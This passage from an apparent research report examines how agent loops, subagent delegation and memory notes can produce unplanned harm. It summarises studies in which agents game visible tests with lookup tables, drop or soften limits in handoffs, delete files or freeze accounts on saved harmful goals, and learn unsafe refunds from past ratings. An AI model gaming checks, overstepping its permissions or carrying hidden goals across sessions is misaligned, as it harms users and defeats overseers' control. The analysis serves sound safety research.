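Suppose the fault is easy and an honest repair succeeds 90% of the time. The chance of emptying the queue on each attempt is still 2%, but the loop nearly always stops at an honest repair first, so the share of runs that do harm falls to about 2%. If the engineers instead rewrite the check so that an empty queue no longer passes, the scaffold discards every attempt that empties it, and the live server loses no orders. The executor's tendency is the same in all three cases. An engineer who replayed only the executor call would see it empty the queue 2% of the time in each case, but replaying the whole system would show that the harm depends on whether emptying the queue is useful.

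The last result depends on each attempt running on a copy of the server. If every attempt acted on the live server, a rewritten check would keep the loop going after the queue had been emptied, but the orders would already be gone. The chance of dropping them at some point would still be 63%. In that design the harm doesn't depend on passing the check, and the loop just gives an occasional mistake many chances to happen. Two scaffolds with the same model, check and rate of harm can therefore get opposite results in a replay test.

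The formula also shows why a safer model may help less than expected. Cutting the chance of emptying the queue tenfold, to 0.2%, would still leave harm in about 12% of runs, because the loop would keep rejecting almost everything else. Allowing fewer attempts also reduces harm. With the original chances, ten attempts lead to harm in about 18% of runs, but the check then passes in only about a quarter of runs.

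Real loops have similar parts. In ZenML's summary of Cursor's system, a judge agent decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. Anthropic has described a coding scaffold with a planner, a generator and an evaluator that grades the generator's work. Yet according to *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), research on reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, has mainly dealt with training rewards. It has not treated the rule that ends an agent's loop as a reward that could be badly specified.

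Selection can produce a harmful means even when nothing in the system can plan. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by varying their code and breeding from the versions that pass the most tests. When researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests of whether the output was in order, GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as in order. In another experiment, a program deleted the files that held the correct answers, which gave every program in the population a perfect score. This is a poor example of selection, because the program that deleted the files gained no advantage over the others.

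Language models make it harder to tell whether a harmful means was unplanned, since a single model call may plan the cheat and the loop around it may only keep the result. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built 30 large programs while an outer loop chose which version to develop further. The agents could see one set of tests, while a hidden set combined the same features in more realistic ways. The gap between the two scores showed how far the visible tests overstated the quality of the work. In one run, the agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. An early version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version just looked up stored answers to the visible tests, and it passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. The loop kept the lookup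 table and discarded the real compiler, but it didn't invent the cheat, because an agent had obtained the answers by running the test programs through an existing compiler.

Such deliberate cheats were rare. More often the agents wrote separate code for each feature, which passed that feature's test but didn't work with the rest. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The features' failure to work together didn't help the program pass, so it is better described as a side effect of writing code to pass narrow tests.

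The outer loop does not seem to be the main cause of these gaps. Zhao and colleagues did not find that loops that always keep the highest score do worse than one that just returns its latest version. With Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points under all three kinds of loop, and the worst loop varied among the other agents. The choice of model mattered more than the loop, and stronger models had smaller gaps. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings they made the worst cases worse.

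Selection can also improve an agent's behaviour if it considers more than whether the result passes. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one model propose four or eight actions at each turn and a stronger model choose one before any of them ran. They prompted the stronger model to favour genuine progress on the task. Success rose by 5% to 10%, and the agents followed instructions better and tested their work more. Such a selector could reject a command that empties a queue of orders, provided its input shows what the queue holds.

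### Is selection a kind of planning?

One can object that the shop's loop is a filter, not a plan. It registers only whether the check passed, and it contains no description of a queue, an order or a customer. It never compared emptying the queue with other options and had no way to search for any. On this view, chance produced the emptying and the filter kept it, so saying that the system emptied the queue in order to pass the check is only a figure of speech.

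The best reply comes from a debate about what it means for something to have a function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function, though nobody designed hearts to do either. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing has the function F if it is there because it does F, and F results from its being there. Hearts are there because they pump. *Functions* (Godfrey-Smith, 1993) describes much of the later work on the subject as refining Wright's idea. The emptying reached the live server because it made the check pass, so by Wright's test making the check pass was its function, even though no call contained a plan for the emptying.

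However, Wright's test seems to count too many effects as functions. *Functional explanation* gives a well-known counterexample in which a pebble props up a rock in a stream, and the current would wash the pebble away if the rock were not there. The pebble is there because it props up the rock, but propping up the rock is surely not its function. The objector can likewise say that the emptied queue's effect explains why it is there but is not its function.

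*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) avoids this result by requiring a certain history. Roughly, a thing has a function if it is a copy of earlier things that had a certain effect, and it exists because they had it. The pebble isn't a copy of anything, so it has no function. GenProg's empty list gains a function once the program has bred further copies from the version that passed. The first emptying in the shop's loop has none, because no earlier emptying led to it. If the scaffold saved the successful command and later runs reused it, those later uses would have a function.

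Millikan also allows a thing to get its function from the device that produced it. Engineers copy retry loops from one project to the next because the loops get checks to pass, so the emptying may get that function from the loop. But engineers also copy the loops because they usually produce working software. If the loop's function is to produce working software, the emptying is a malfunction, and the loop keeps its function anyway, as a broken can opener does. The reply works only if the loop's function is to pass the check, and an engineer at the shop could reasonably deny that.

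The objector can find one more answer in Millikan's own account. Clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle, but they have no purpose. Emptying the queue might likewise have functioned as a way to pass the check without being *for* that. So the objector can accept every number in the worked example and still refuse to call the harm a means.

Both sides predict that the harm will stop when an empty queue no longer passes the check, so that experiment can't decide between them. Testing a harm that needs preparation is more informative. Suppose the queue is locked, and unlocking it doesn't by itself help an attempt pass. If an attempt has a 2% chance of unlocking the queue and then a 2% chance of emptying it, it does both only 0.04% of the time. With honest repairs still at 1%, the formula gives harm in about 2.5% of runs, down from 63%. The objector predicts this steep fall, because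 a filter that registers only passes doesn't favor attempts that only unlock the queue. A system that planned to empty the queue would unlock it first, so the lock would reduce the harm much less.

Someone who holds the selection view can accept that fall, but would also expect the harm to become more common as the scaffold allows more attempts, and to switch to whatever other shortcut the check accepts. If later runs copy a successful shortcut, the shortcut and any preparation it needs should appear on the first attempt, without a model having to work them out again.

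Many real loops would give mixed results, because they pass the last error message or the last version of the code to the next attempt. A later call can then build on an earlier failure, which can't happen in the shop's loop because every attempt starts with the same input. The lookup-table compiler looks more like planning on this test, since the agent had to collect the answers first, and only storing them afterward could raise its score.

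## What is lost when work is delegated to subagents?

Suppose the user in the release example had also said not to change anything the plant's operators rely on. The planner copies this instruction into its plan, so the executor has it too. The executor then starts a subagent with the prompt "find out why check 7 fails and make it pass". The subagent, whose input doesn't include the user's instruction, sets S-12 low and reports that the check passes.

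An executor can leave a limit out of a task description more easily than a goal. A missing goal is obvious at once because the subagent has nothing to do, but a subagent missing a limit can still do the work, perhaps faster, and send back a report that looks like success. Like the shop's planner, the executor writes before anyone has identified the obstacle, and a sentence about plant operators doesn't look relevant to a failing software check.

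The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that every subagent prompt state the exact question, the allowed sources and actions, the success criteria, and when to stop and report uncertainty. It adds, "Never delegate 'fix everything'." A list of allowed actions would have helped here if it had ruled out writing to plant signals. But the user's limit was about a result, and the executor could have turned it into a list of actions only if it knew which signals the operators use.

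### How a limit gets weaker on the way

Handoffs also lose facts that would have helped the task. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes an agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, that was building a tool to check documents for compliance. The main agent's instructions named the field that would hold each attached file, but its prompt to the subagent left the name out. The subagent's code tried three other names, and the finished tool never read the contract it was supposed to review. Subagents also leave facts out of what they report back. In a case from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a subagent couldn't open a web page because the site bars robots, but it didn't report this, so the main agent kept sending requests that ran into the same obstacle. Neither omission served anyone's goal, so a missing fact is weak evidence that an agent left it out on purpose.

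A handoff can also mention a limit but word it so that the next agent doesn't treat it as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,296 runs in which a reviewer with the full record correctly found that an action still lacked something it required, such as an approval. A second call wrote a handoff, and an executor that could see the handoff but not the full policy chose what to do. In one example, the handoff mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline, and the executor tried to send the document.

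When the handoff carried the limit unchanged, the executor never took the forbidden action. When the handoff left the approval for someone later in the chain to handle, the limit was weakened or gone in 76.7% of runs, and the executor took the forbidden action in 60.8%. Repeated summarizing damaged more of the limits (97.2%) but led to fewer forbidden actions (31.9%).

The researchers also tested repairs on 64 damaged handoffs. Restoring the full limit cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. Telling the executor to check for authorization cut them to 1.6%, but it left the handoff unchanged, so any later agent that relied on it would start from the same mistake.

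These rates shouldn't be read as rates for ordinary work, because the researchers chose how the handoffs would distort the limits and told the executor not to let a caveat alone stop it. The experiment shows how a weakened limit affects the next agent, but it shows much less about how often agents weaken limits unprompted.

### One agent against a team of the same model

The fullest comparison of delegated and undivided work is *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). It compares single agents with teams running the same model on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with an ethical one.

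Ten of the tasks were requests to a consulting firm, modelled on conduct that US federal agencies had penalised, such as discriminatory lending and cheating on emissions tests. Team members had roles, such as cost analyst or web-search intern. They emailed each other, and one wrote the final proposal. Language models graded the proposals from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics grade measured agreement with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how its models should behave. To make the comparison fairer, the single agent also got the list of roles and an instruction to simulate a discussion among them.

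In the other two tasks, agents wrote a program, which the researchers graded by running it. One program had to pick 50 news articles that would draw as many views as possible, with misinformation below 5%. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while keeping down both the average cost and the number of missed cases. No program could meet both goals in either task. In the teams, a manager agent split the work into tickets for coding agents, which approved one another's code.

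With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than the single agent on business and worse on ethics in all three settings. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's for Opus 4.1 and its successor, where scores range from 0 to 1.

| | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
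| News recommendation | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

One of the consulting requests came from a bank that wanted its consumer lending to earn 25% more. The bank noted that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and certain minority communities, who extended their loans and paid late fees. A single agent refused to target them and proposed fairer products instead. It scored 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team of agents proposed targeting postcodes with household incomes below $45,000, designing products around refinancing every 18 months, and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators. The team scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

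Refusals account for only part of the gap in ethics grades between single agents and teams. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a high grade. Without refusals, the consultancy gap fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the 1 to 7 scale, so about 78% of it remained.

The gap might also have come from the language models that graded the proposals, which could have rewarded cautious wording. To check, the researchers asked crowdworkers to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if a company followed them, without saying which system had written each one. Only one crowdworker rated each proposal. On a scale from 0 to 1, team proposals averaged 0.38 and single-agent proposals 0.72. The language models had given the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85, so they probably overstated the difference, but most of it also appeared in the human ratings.

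The result depends heavily on the model. With Opus 4.5, the gap between single agents and teams nearly closed in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In news recommendation, it improved both equally, so the gap stayed the same. Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's. GPT-4.1 had little or no gap, because its single agents scored low on ethics too. GPT-5-mini's teams often failed at basics such as formatting an email. Grading the GPT models against OpenAI's own published rules revealed a difference in only some scenarios.

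Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that neither this study nor others like it show that the single agents were perfectly aligned. That is a fair objection to any claim that aligned agents form misaligned teams. The narrower finding, that dividing the work changed what the same model produced, doesn't depend on the single agents being perfectly aligned.

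### What the transcripts contained

Shen and colleagues found two patterns in the transcripts that might explain the gap. One was that limits were lost when a manager divided the task. Agents with broad roles in the consultancy raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering them. In news recommendation, most single agents (30 of 50) combined a language model's judgement with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capitals, while most teams (37 of 50) used a language model's judgement alone.

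The other was that agents that noticed a problem failed to change the outcome. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the agents that had sent them. The agent that wrote the proposal therefore received material mainly from those that had gone along. This excluded the objectors much as the shop's loop discarded every attempt that failed the check, and no agent needed to decide to silence them. In the software team, one agent wrote a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had built a more balanced method itself, but deferred and approved the request without mentioning the conflict.

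Both patterns come from reading transcripts, which can suggest a cause but can't show how much of the gap it explains. Four of the same researchers tried to measure this in a follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026).

### When everyone assumes someone else is checking

In psychology, diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to the others. Srinivasan and colleagues tested five Claude models for it, using teams of one manager and eight coders on the same two programming jobs. The table shows how many percentage points the teams fell below a single agent in the share of sepsis cases caught and the share of recommended articles that were genuine.

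| | Sepsis | News recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Opus 4.5's good sepsis result in the first study therefore didn't mean the problem had been solved, although the teams in the two studies worked differently. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a developer can't predict a team's behaviour from the model's general ability, or even from the same team's result on another task.

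A language model then read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on sepsis, but the difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. On news recommendation, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap. The researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them, so even the sepsis result doesn't prove that they caused the difference.

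An agent is often right to stay within its assigned task. As Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge, a coder that rewrites its neighbours' files whenever it disagrees with them would be dangerous in another way. But all eight coders can properly keep to their own modules and leave nobody to check whether the whole program lets patients die.

### Does review by other agents help?

In tests by Srinivasan and colleagues, having agents check each other's work did not reliably close the gap. They tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager, then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap either.

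Two changes did work when combined. The manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and made one coder responsible for meeting them, with permission to edit any file. This brought the teams' sepsis scores back to the level of single agents or slightly above. On news recommendation, most models' teams scored within a few points of the single agent, but Opus 4.6's teams scored about 8 points lower.

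The two changes seem to repair different losses. On the sepsis job, the document alone raised the teams' scores by about 15 points, though agents didn't test the program or notice harm any more often than before. The document put the limit back into every coder's input, and the coders apparently made more cautious choices within their own modules. Naming one responsible coder raised scores by about 26 points, mostly through more testing and fixing. The equivalent in the release example would be to send the user's limit to every subagent and have one agent check the finished release against it.

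Some groups of models are safer than their members. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) cites a medical study, NOHARM, in which combining several models reduced harmful advice, and suggests that models from different companies catch each other's errors. The models on such a panel discuss the same case, whereas agents on a software team divide the job and may run on copies of one model, so a reviewing agent may lack both the full context and a different perspective. Even a panel can fail if its members just agree with each other. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) found that apparent agreement among other models led GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not Claude Sonnet 4.6, to abandon correct answers.

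### Were these harms means?

Neither study examined whether the harms helped achieve the business goal or were only side effects, so the following analysis of their set-ups is this report's own.

In the news task, misinformation can clearly be a means. The researchers assigned higher view counts, on average, to false articles, so a program gets more views by recommending them. They could run a replay test by reassigning the view counts so that genuine articles are just as popular, then having the teams build the program again. If misinformation was a means, the new programs should recommend less of it.

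They shouldn't expect it to vanish, though. Half of the test articles in the follow-up were false, so a program that ignored the limit and gained nothing from misinformation would still fill about half its list with it. The teams' lists were about 25% false on average, so the typical team was still filtering out misinformation, but less well than a single agent, whose lists were about 13% false. (A full list had to be at least 10% false because there weren't enough genuine articles to fill it.) Some of that difference may come from the incentive to get extra views and some from neglect of the limit, and only the replay could separate the two.

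In the most striking run of the first study, the harm may not have been a means to anything. The task description limited misinformation to 5%, but one agent's documentation for the team's program gave the target as 20%. Another agent wrote ranking code that put the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. The resulting list was 88% false and drew 4.1 million views, while the single agent's list in the corresponding run was 20% false and drew 2.7 million.

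The team's ranking formula contained no estimate of views, even though the results look like those of a team that sacrificed the truth for views. If the test articles were the same as in the follow-up, the list with the most possible views would have been 72% false, so the team recommended more misinformation than it needed to maximize views. The code resembles a queue for human moderators, which puts the most suspicious articles first, and the agent that wrote it may have had something like that in mind. If so, the extra views were a lucky result of a mistake. The finished program would recommend the same articles even if nobody read them, so for the program, at least, misinformation was not a means to views.

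The sepsis task is harder to classify. In the follow-up's version, treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, with a target of at most $1,000 per patient on average. If the program treats *n* of the 100 test patients, then

average cost = $500 + $35 × *n*,

so it can treat at most 14. Since 28 of them had sepsis, any program that meets the target sends home at least 14 people with a fatal illness.

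Withholding treatment is a means, because it saves the hospital $3,500 each time. The missed illness adds nothing to that saving, since the hospital would save the same amount if the patient it sent home were healthy. If another hospital treated, at its own expense, every sepsis patient the program discharged, the illness would no longer go untreated, but the first hospital would still save the money, and a program built to save money would still send the same people home. By that test, the missed illness is a side effect, like the experiment lost with the full disk.

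An engineer could easily get the opposite answer by changing the wrong fact. If treatment cost the same as discharge, a sensible program would treat everyone, and the missed cases would disappear. They would disappear because the program no longer had a reason to withhold treatment, but the engineer could mistake this for proof that the missed cases had been useful.

Calling these deaths a side effect has a practical use. Rewording the program's instructions can't remove a side effect that follows from arithmetic, so somebody has to raise the budget or give up the cost target. The label may still seem perverse, because the budget can't be met without the deaths. This is the problem of closeness again, and the case resembles the munitions plant that shares a wall with a school.

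Harm is a system-level means only if it is also true that no single call planned it, and the evidence for this is thinner. In the consultancy, the proposals spelled out whom to target and how, so the call that wrote the final text contained the harmful plan, whatever the other agents knew. In the programming jobs, the task description stated both goals, and a manager or coder may have knowingly traded one for the other. Average scores can't rule this out. Someone would have to check, run by run, which calls had the limit in their input and whether any of them weighed it against the business goal.

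### A person who divides the work

A person can also get harm done by dividing a task among helpers who each see only an innocent part. The helpers resemble the subagents, but the person who divided the work knows the whole plan and benefits from the helpers' ignorance. If one part stopped being useful, that person would replace it. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied requests whose harmful aim came from the user, and found that delegation made four of six models more likely to carry them out. The other two became less likely to do so because the first agent tended to refuse before anything reached a subagent.

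In the release example, the user wanted the operators protected, but the executor's prompt didn't mention this. Nobody in the system left it out deliberately, as the scheming person would. But an agent that writes prompts for subagents could come to do so, and its prompts alone wouldn't reveal the change, because they would read the same whether it dropped a limit for brevity or because the limit was in the way.

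To test whether a main agent omits limits by accident or because they obstruct its goal, researchers could give it two limits of the same length, only one of which obstructs the goal, and count how often each reaches the subagents. If the agent drops both equally often, the handoff loses information regardless of whether it obstructs the goal, as with the missing field name in *AppSci-Bench*. If the agent drops the obstructive limit much more often, and the difference disappears when that limit no longer obstructs anything, then omitting the limit has become a means to the goal.

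## Can memory carry a plan across sessions?

An agent can hand over work to a subagent through a prompt within a single run, or to a later session through a stored note, even weeks afterward. Like a prompt, a note can leave out a limit or a purpose, and by the time a session reads it, there may be nobody to ask about what is missing.

Suppose a session in the release example finds that check 7 fails while S-12 is high, but it doesn't have permission to write to plant signals. It could save the whole plan: "The release can't go out while S-12 is high. Once a session has write access, set S-12 low and release." Or it could save only the instruction "Set S-12 low before each release", which a later session can follow without knowing why. Harm could even come from notes that never mention S-12. Over months, many sessions might save accurate remarks such as "setting the pump signal low cleared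 check 4" and "the user was pleased that the release was on time". A session that reads them all might then silence the alarm, though no earlier session had considered doing so.

If a session saves a whole plan, it has already worked out both the goal and the way to reach it, and memory only carries the plan forward. Accumulated remarks are more likely to produce a system-level means, since there may never have been a plan. If memory holds only a bare instruction, an earlier session may have had a reason for it, but the session that acts on it doesn't have that reason.

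### A goal that waits for an opportunity

*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay et al., 2026) tested whether an agent can pass on a harmful goal to a later session when it can't act on the goal itself. Each run had two sessions. In the first, standing instructions gave the agent a harmful goal, and a user gave it an ordinary task. The agent had a tool for saving notes but lacked some tool, permission or occasion that the goal required. In the second session, the agent had ordinary instructions and a different task, and could take the harmful action. It saw nothing of the first session except the saved notes.

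In one scenario, the first session's instructions led the agent to treat a folder of team documents as a security risk that it should delete. It couldn't do so in that session. The user had asked only for an analysis of a settings file, so the agent had no delete tool, and its copy of the project didn't include the folder. It saved a note to delete the folder later. The second session's user asked for a routine update to the project, which came with permission to delete files. The agent followed the note and deleted the folder, which held the team's only copy of its operating instructions.

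In half of the 20 scenarios, the action, such as deleting the only off-site backup, was harmful in almost any setting. In the other half, the action was wrong in context, such as rewording an email that the user had asked the agent to send unchanged. A run counted as a success only if the agent saved the goal in the first session and made a particular tool call in the second, which a program could check.

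The researchers tested 11 models with two kinds of instructions. One kind stated the goal outright and could suggest carrying it into later sessions. The other described only what the agent valued, for example that its continued operation was essential to its users. The table shows how often the models both saved the goal and carried it out, over eight runs of each scenario with each model.

| | Goal stated | Only values described |
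|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 58% | 18% |
| Harmful in almost any setting | 48% | 14% |
| Wrong in context | 68% | 22% |
| Model with the lowest rate | 21% (Claude Opus 5) | 4% (Mistral Medium) |
| Model with the highest rate | 85% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 62% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

These figures leave out Claude Fable 5 because its provider's safety filters blocked 15 of the 20 scenarios. It also passed a goal on in at least one of the other five. As a control, the researchers ran the same pairs of sessions without the harmful instructions, and the agents never pursued the goal. For example, at a simulated bank's fraud desk, Gemini 3.1 Pro froze an innocent customer's account in seven of eight runs with either kind of harmful instructions and in none of eight without them.

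Some goals lasted a long time. The researchers took ten combinations of model and scenario and inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the original two sessions. The inserted sessions could add notes but not delete any. They added many notes in eight of the ten combinations, and in five of those eight the harmful action stayed nearly as common as at the start. It did not in the other three, which were the three most harmful scenarios in the test. In one of these, the eleventh inserted session saved a warning that the earlier note was malicious.

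A model may act on a saved goal that it would rarely have saved itself. GPT-5.6 Sol destroyed a colleague's branch of code in two of eight runs when it wrote the memory note itself, and in all eight when Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote it. In a matched set of runs, having another model screen each note cut the success rate from 71% to 34%, and removing the memory tool cut it to 11%.

The experiment doesn't show how often agents do this in ordinary use. The misalignment came from a prompt, and an automated search looked for the most effective prompt for each model and scenario. The search also covered the values-only prompts, so 18% is the rate for values selected because they led to the harm. One such prompt described an agent that keeps working notes on what each environment permits, which comes close to suggesting the method. Das and colleagues claim only that goals can pass between sessions in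 this way, and they acknowledge that misalignment from training might behave differently. Some evidence doesn't involve a prompted goal. *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that some OpenAI models in training wrote unauthorised instructions into summaries for later contexts.

The experiment also provides little evidence about system-level means, because the first session already contained the plan and the harmful goal that the two sessions pursued together. Even with the values-only prompts, the agent in that session worked out the goal and decided to save it.

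### An instruction that outlives its reason

A note can also have too much influence when no session had a harmful goal. In many systems, a model condenses conversations into short notes rather than storing them word for word, a step called consolidation. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, examined what gets lost in this step. They wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it, and in the other it came from somewhere else, such as a third party's report or a suggestion from the assistant that the user never took up. Both histories can produce the same note, such as "The user lives in Seattle", even though only the user's own statement should be enough to change the user's profile.

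The researchers combined seven ways of writing notes, most of them based on widely used memory systems, with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some notes gave a claim more authority than its source had. The one exception saved none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the systems saved 26% of these claims in some form, and gave too much authority to 17.8% of all the claims. So about two thirds of the saved claims had lost the information that should have limited their use. In a separate test, models that had to act on notes with no indication of their source took an unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases.

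This problem seems easier to fix than a hidden goal. When the researchers required the note-writing model to keep the claim, 55.8% of the unauthorised claims gained authority. The share fell to 9.9% when they also told the model to record who had said what and whether the user had agreed. In a test of a full system, automatically labelling each note's source cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero, and the system did just as well on legitimate tasks.

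Zhan and colleagues measured how summaries lose sources. They didn't measure lost reasons, but a summary can drop those just as easily. One of their categories covers procedures from outside documents that become standing rules. For example, "Set S-12 low before each release" could have begun as a line in a contractor's guide to testing the gate with the plant shut down.

An agent that starts a session with the instruction but not the reason for it may pursue the low signal for its own sake. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) raises the general risk that an agent may mistake an instrumental goal, which only serves a further goal, for its main one. In its experiment, agents had to maximise profit for a simulated hedge fund. Recent models kept to that goal under pressure, but often abandoned it if their input included the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted from it.

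An instruction without a reason also complicates the replay test. Suppose the engineers make check 7 depend on the maintenance lamp and rerun only the latest session, with the note already in its memory. The session still sets S-12 low because it is following the note, so the silence doesn't look like a means. If they rerun the earlier session too, it finds that the lamp is blocking the gate and saves a note about the lamp. The later session then leaves the alarm alone. The harm's usefulness mattered when the earlier session wrote the note, but not when the later session followed it. Similarly, the thermostat couldn't adapt to the altered heater, but its designers would have.

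Engineers should therefore start the replay from a point before the note was written. They should also check whether deleting the note is enough. If the note is now the only reason for the silence, deleting it ends the silence. But if S-12 still blocks the gate, another session may find the same solution and save it again.

### Notes that are harmless one by one

The best evidence of harm that wasn't planned in any earlier session comes from agents that learn from their own records while the underlying model stays the same. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes such an agent, which saves runs that received good feedback and later retrieves the ones most similar to its current task. This resembles the shop's loop, which kept whatever passed the check, except that here the saved results influence later attempts.

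Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, ran a customer-service agent through 100 rounds with simulated users and tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. Nobody had told it to give away the company's money, and the record it learned from was accurate.

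In a larger test, the researchers wrote the past records themselves, for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Seven models behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average, acting against the interests of the user or the company by repeating what had succeeded in the records. Without the records, none of them behaved unsafely. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Telling the models to treat the records only as references cut the average rate of unsafe behavior to 51.4%.

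The refunds are the clearest candidate so far for a harm that became a means without an earlier plan. But the records present the goal and the means together, so the model may have reasoned, in the call that read them, that a refund would earn a good rating. In that case the model planned the harm during that call, and the refund is an ordinary means. If the model only copied what earlier sessions had done, the records and the agent's design selected the refund. Researchers could distinguish these cases by giving the agent records in which refunds are just as common but bring low ratings. An agent that copies would keep giving refunds, while one that pursues ratings would stop.

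A single lucky episode seems to have caused the sudden change in the refund case. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more gradual effect. The agents saved notes only from harmless tasks and then received harmful requests, either on the web or in a simulated household. All seven models complied with more of these requests than before. GPT-4o complied more often when given more notes at a time.

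Longer inputs can make models less careful, so the researchers also removed the notes and added text of the same length to the standing instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful web requests that each agent carried out.

| | No notes | With notes | Extra text instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
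| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the notes was therefore the main cause. According to Zhao and colleagues, most of the notes explained how to get things done but not when to refuse. Adding notes about past refusals helped, but it also made the agents refuse harmless requests. Shao and colleagues saw a similar decline in a coding agent. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code at first, and 54.4% after it had saved strategies from three rounds of fixing bugs.

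The notes weakened a limit on these agents, as the handoffs to subagents did. The notes didn't give the agents a new harmful means, because the agents did harm at a user's request. In the release example, a hundred notes about getting checks to pass could make a session less likely to stop and ask what S-12 is. Summaries can weaken a limit in a similar way, or strengthen a goal. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated rewriting could turn a mild preference into a strong one, so "the user likes releases to be on time" might become "releases must never be late".

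How far this applies to current models is uncertain, since most of the models in the two studies below are more than a year old. Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, stored answers that an evaluator had chosen partly for their length and gave them to another agent. An older DeepSeek model picked up the preference for length, but a newer one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not. The study was small, with a single run for Claude. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that biased memories made tool calls worse in every model it tested, while neutral memories had little effect. Newer models may ignore some kinds of bias in their memories and still act on others.

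### Can a note be part of a mind?

So far, we have treated a note as something a session reads. If a note could also be part of what the system believes or intends, the system might still have a plan between sessions, when no model is running. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The extended mind* that written records can play this role for people. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the exhibition too, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes to the museum. We would normally say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

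They list four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

- He rarely acts on a matter without consulting the notebook if it has relevant information.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary, because people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

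A later session might read "Set S-12 low before each release" without knowing why. If the scaffold loads the note at the start of every session, the note has the first two features, arguably more clearly than Otto's notebook, which he can't read in the dark. The third feature, automatic acceptance, varies between agents. In the experiments by Das and colleagues, some agents still followed a note after 100 sessions, while others examined and rejected it. The fourth feature is harder to apply, even if we ignore the word "consciously". An earlier session wrote the note, which counts as the system's own past acceptance only if the two sessions belong to one agent. A claim that slipped into memory from a stranger's report, as in the study by Zhan and colleagues, wouldn't qualify.

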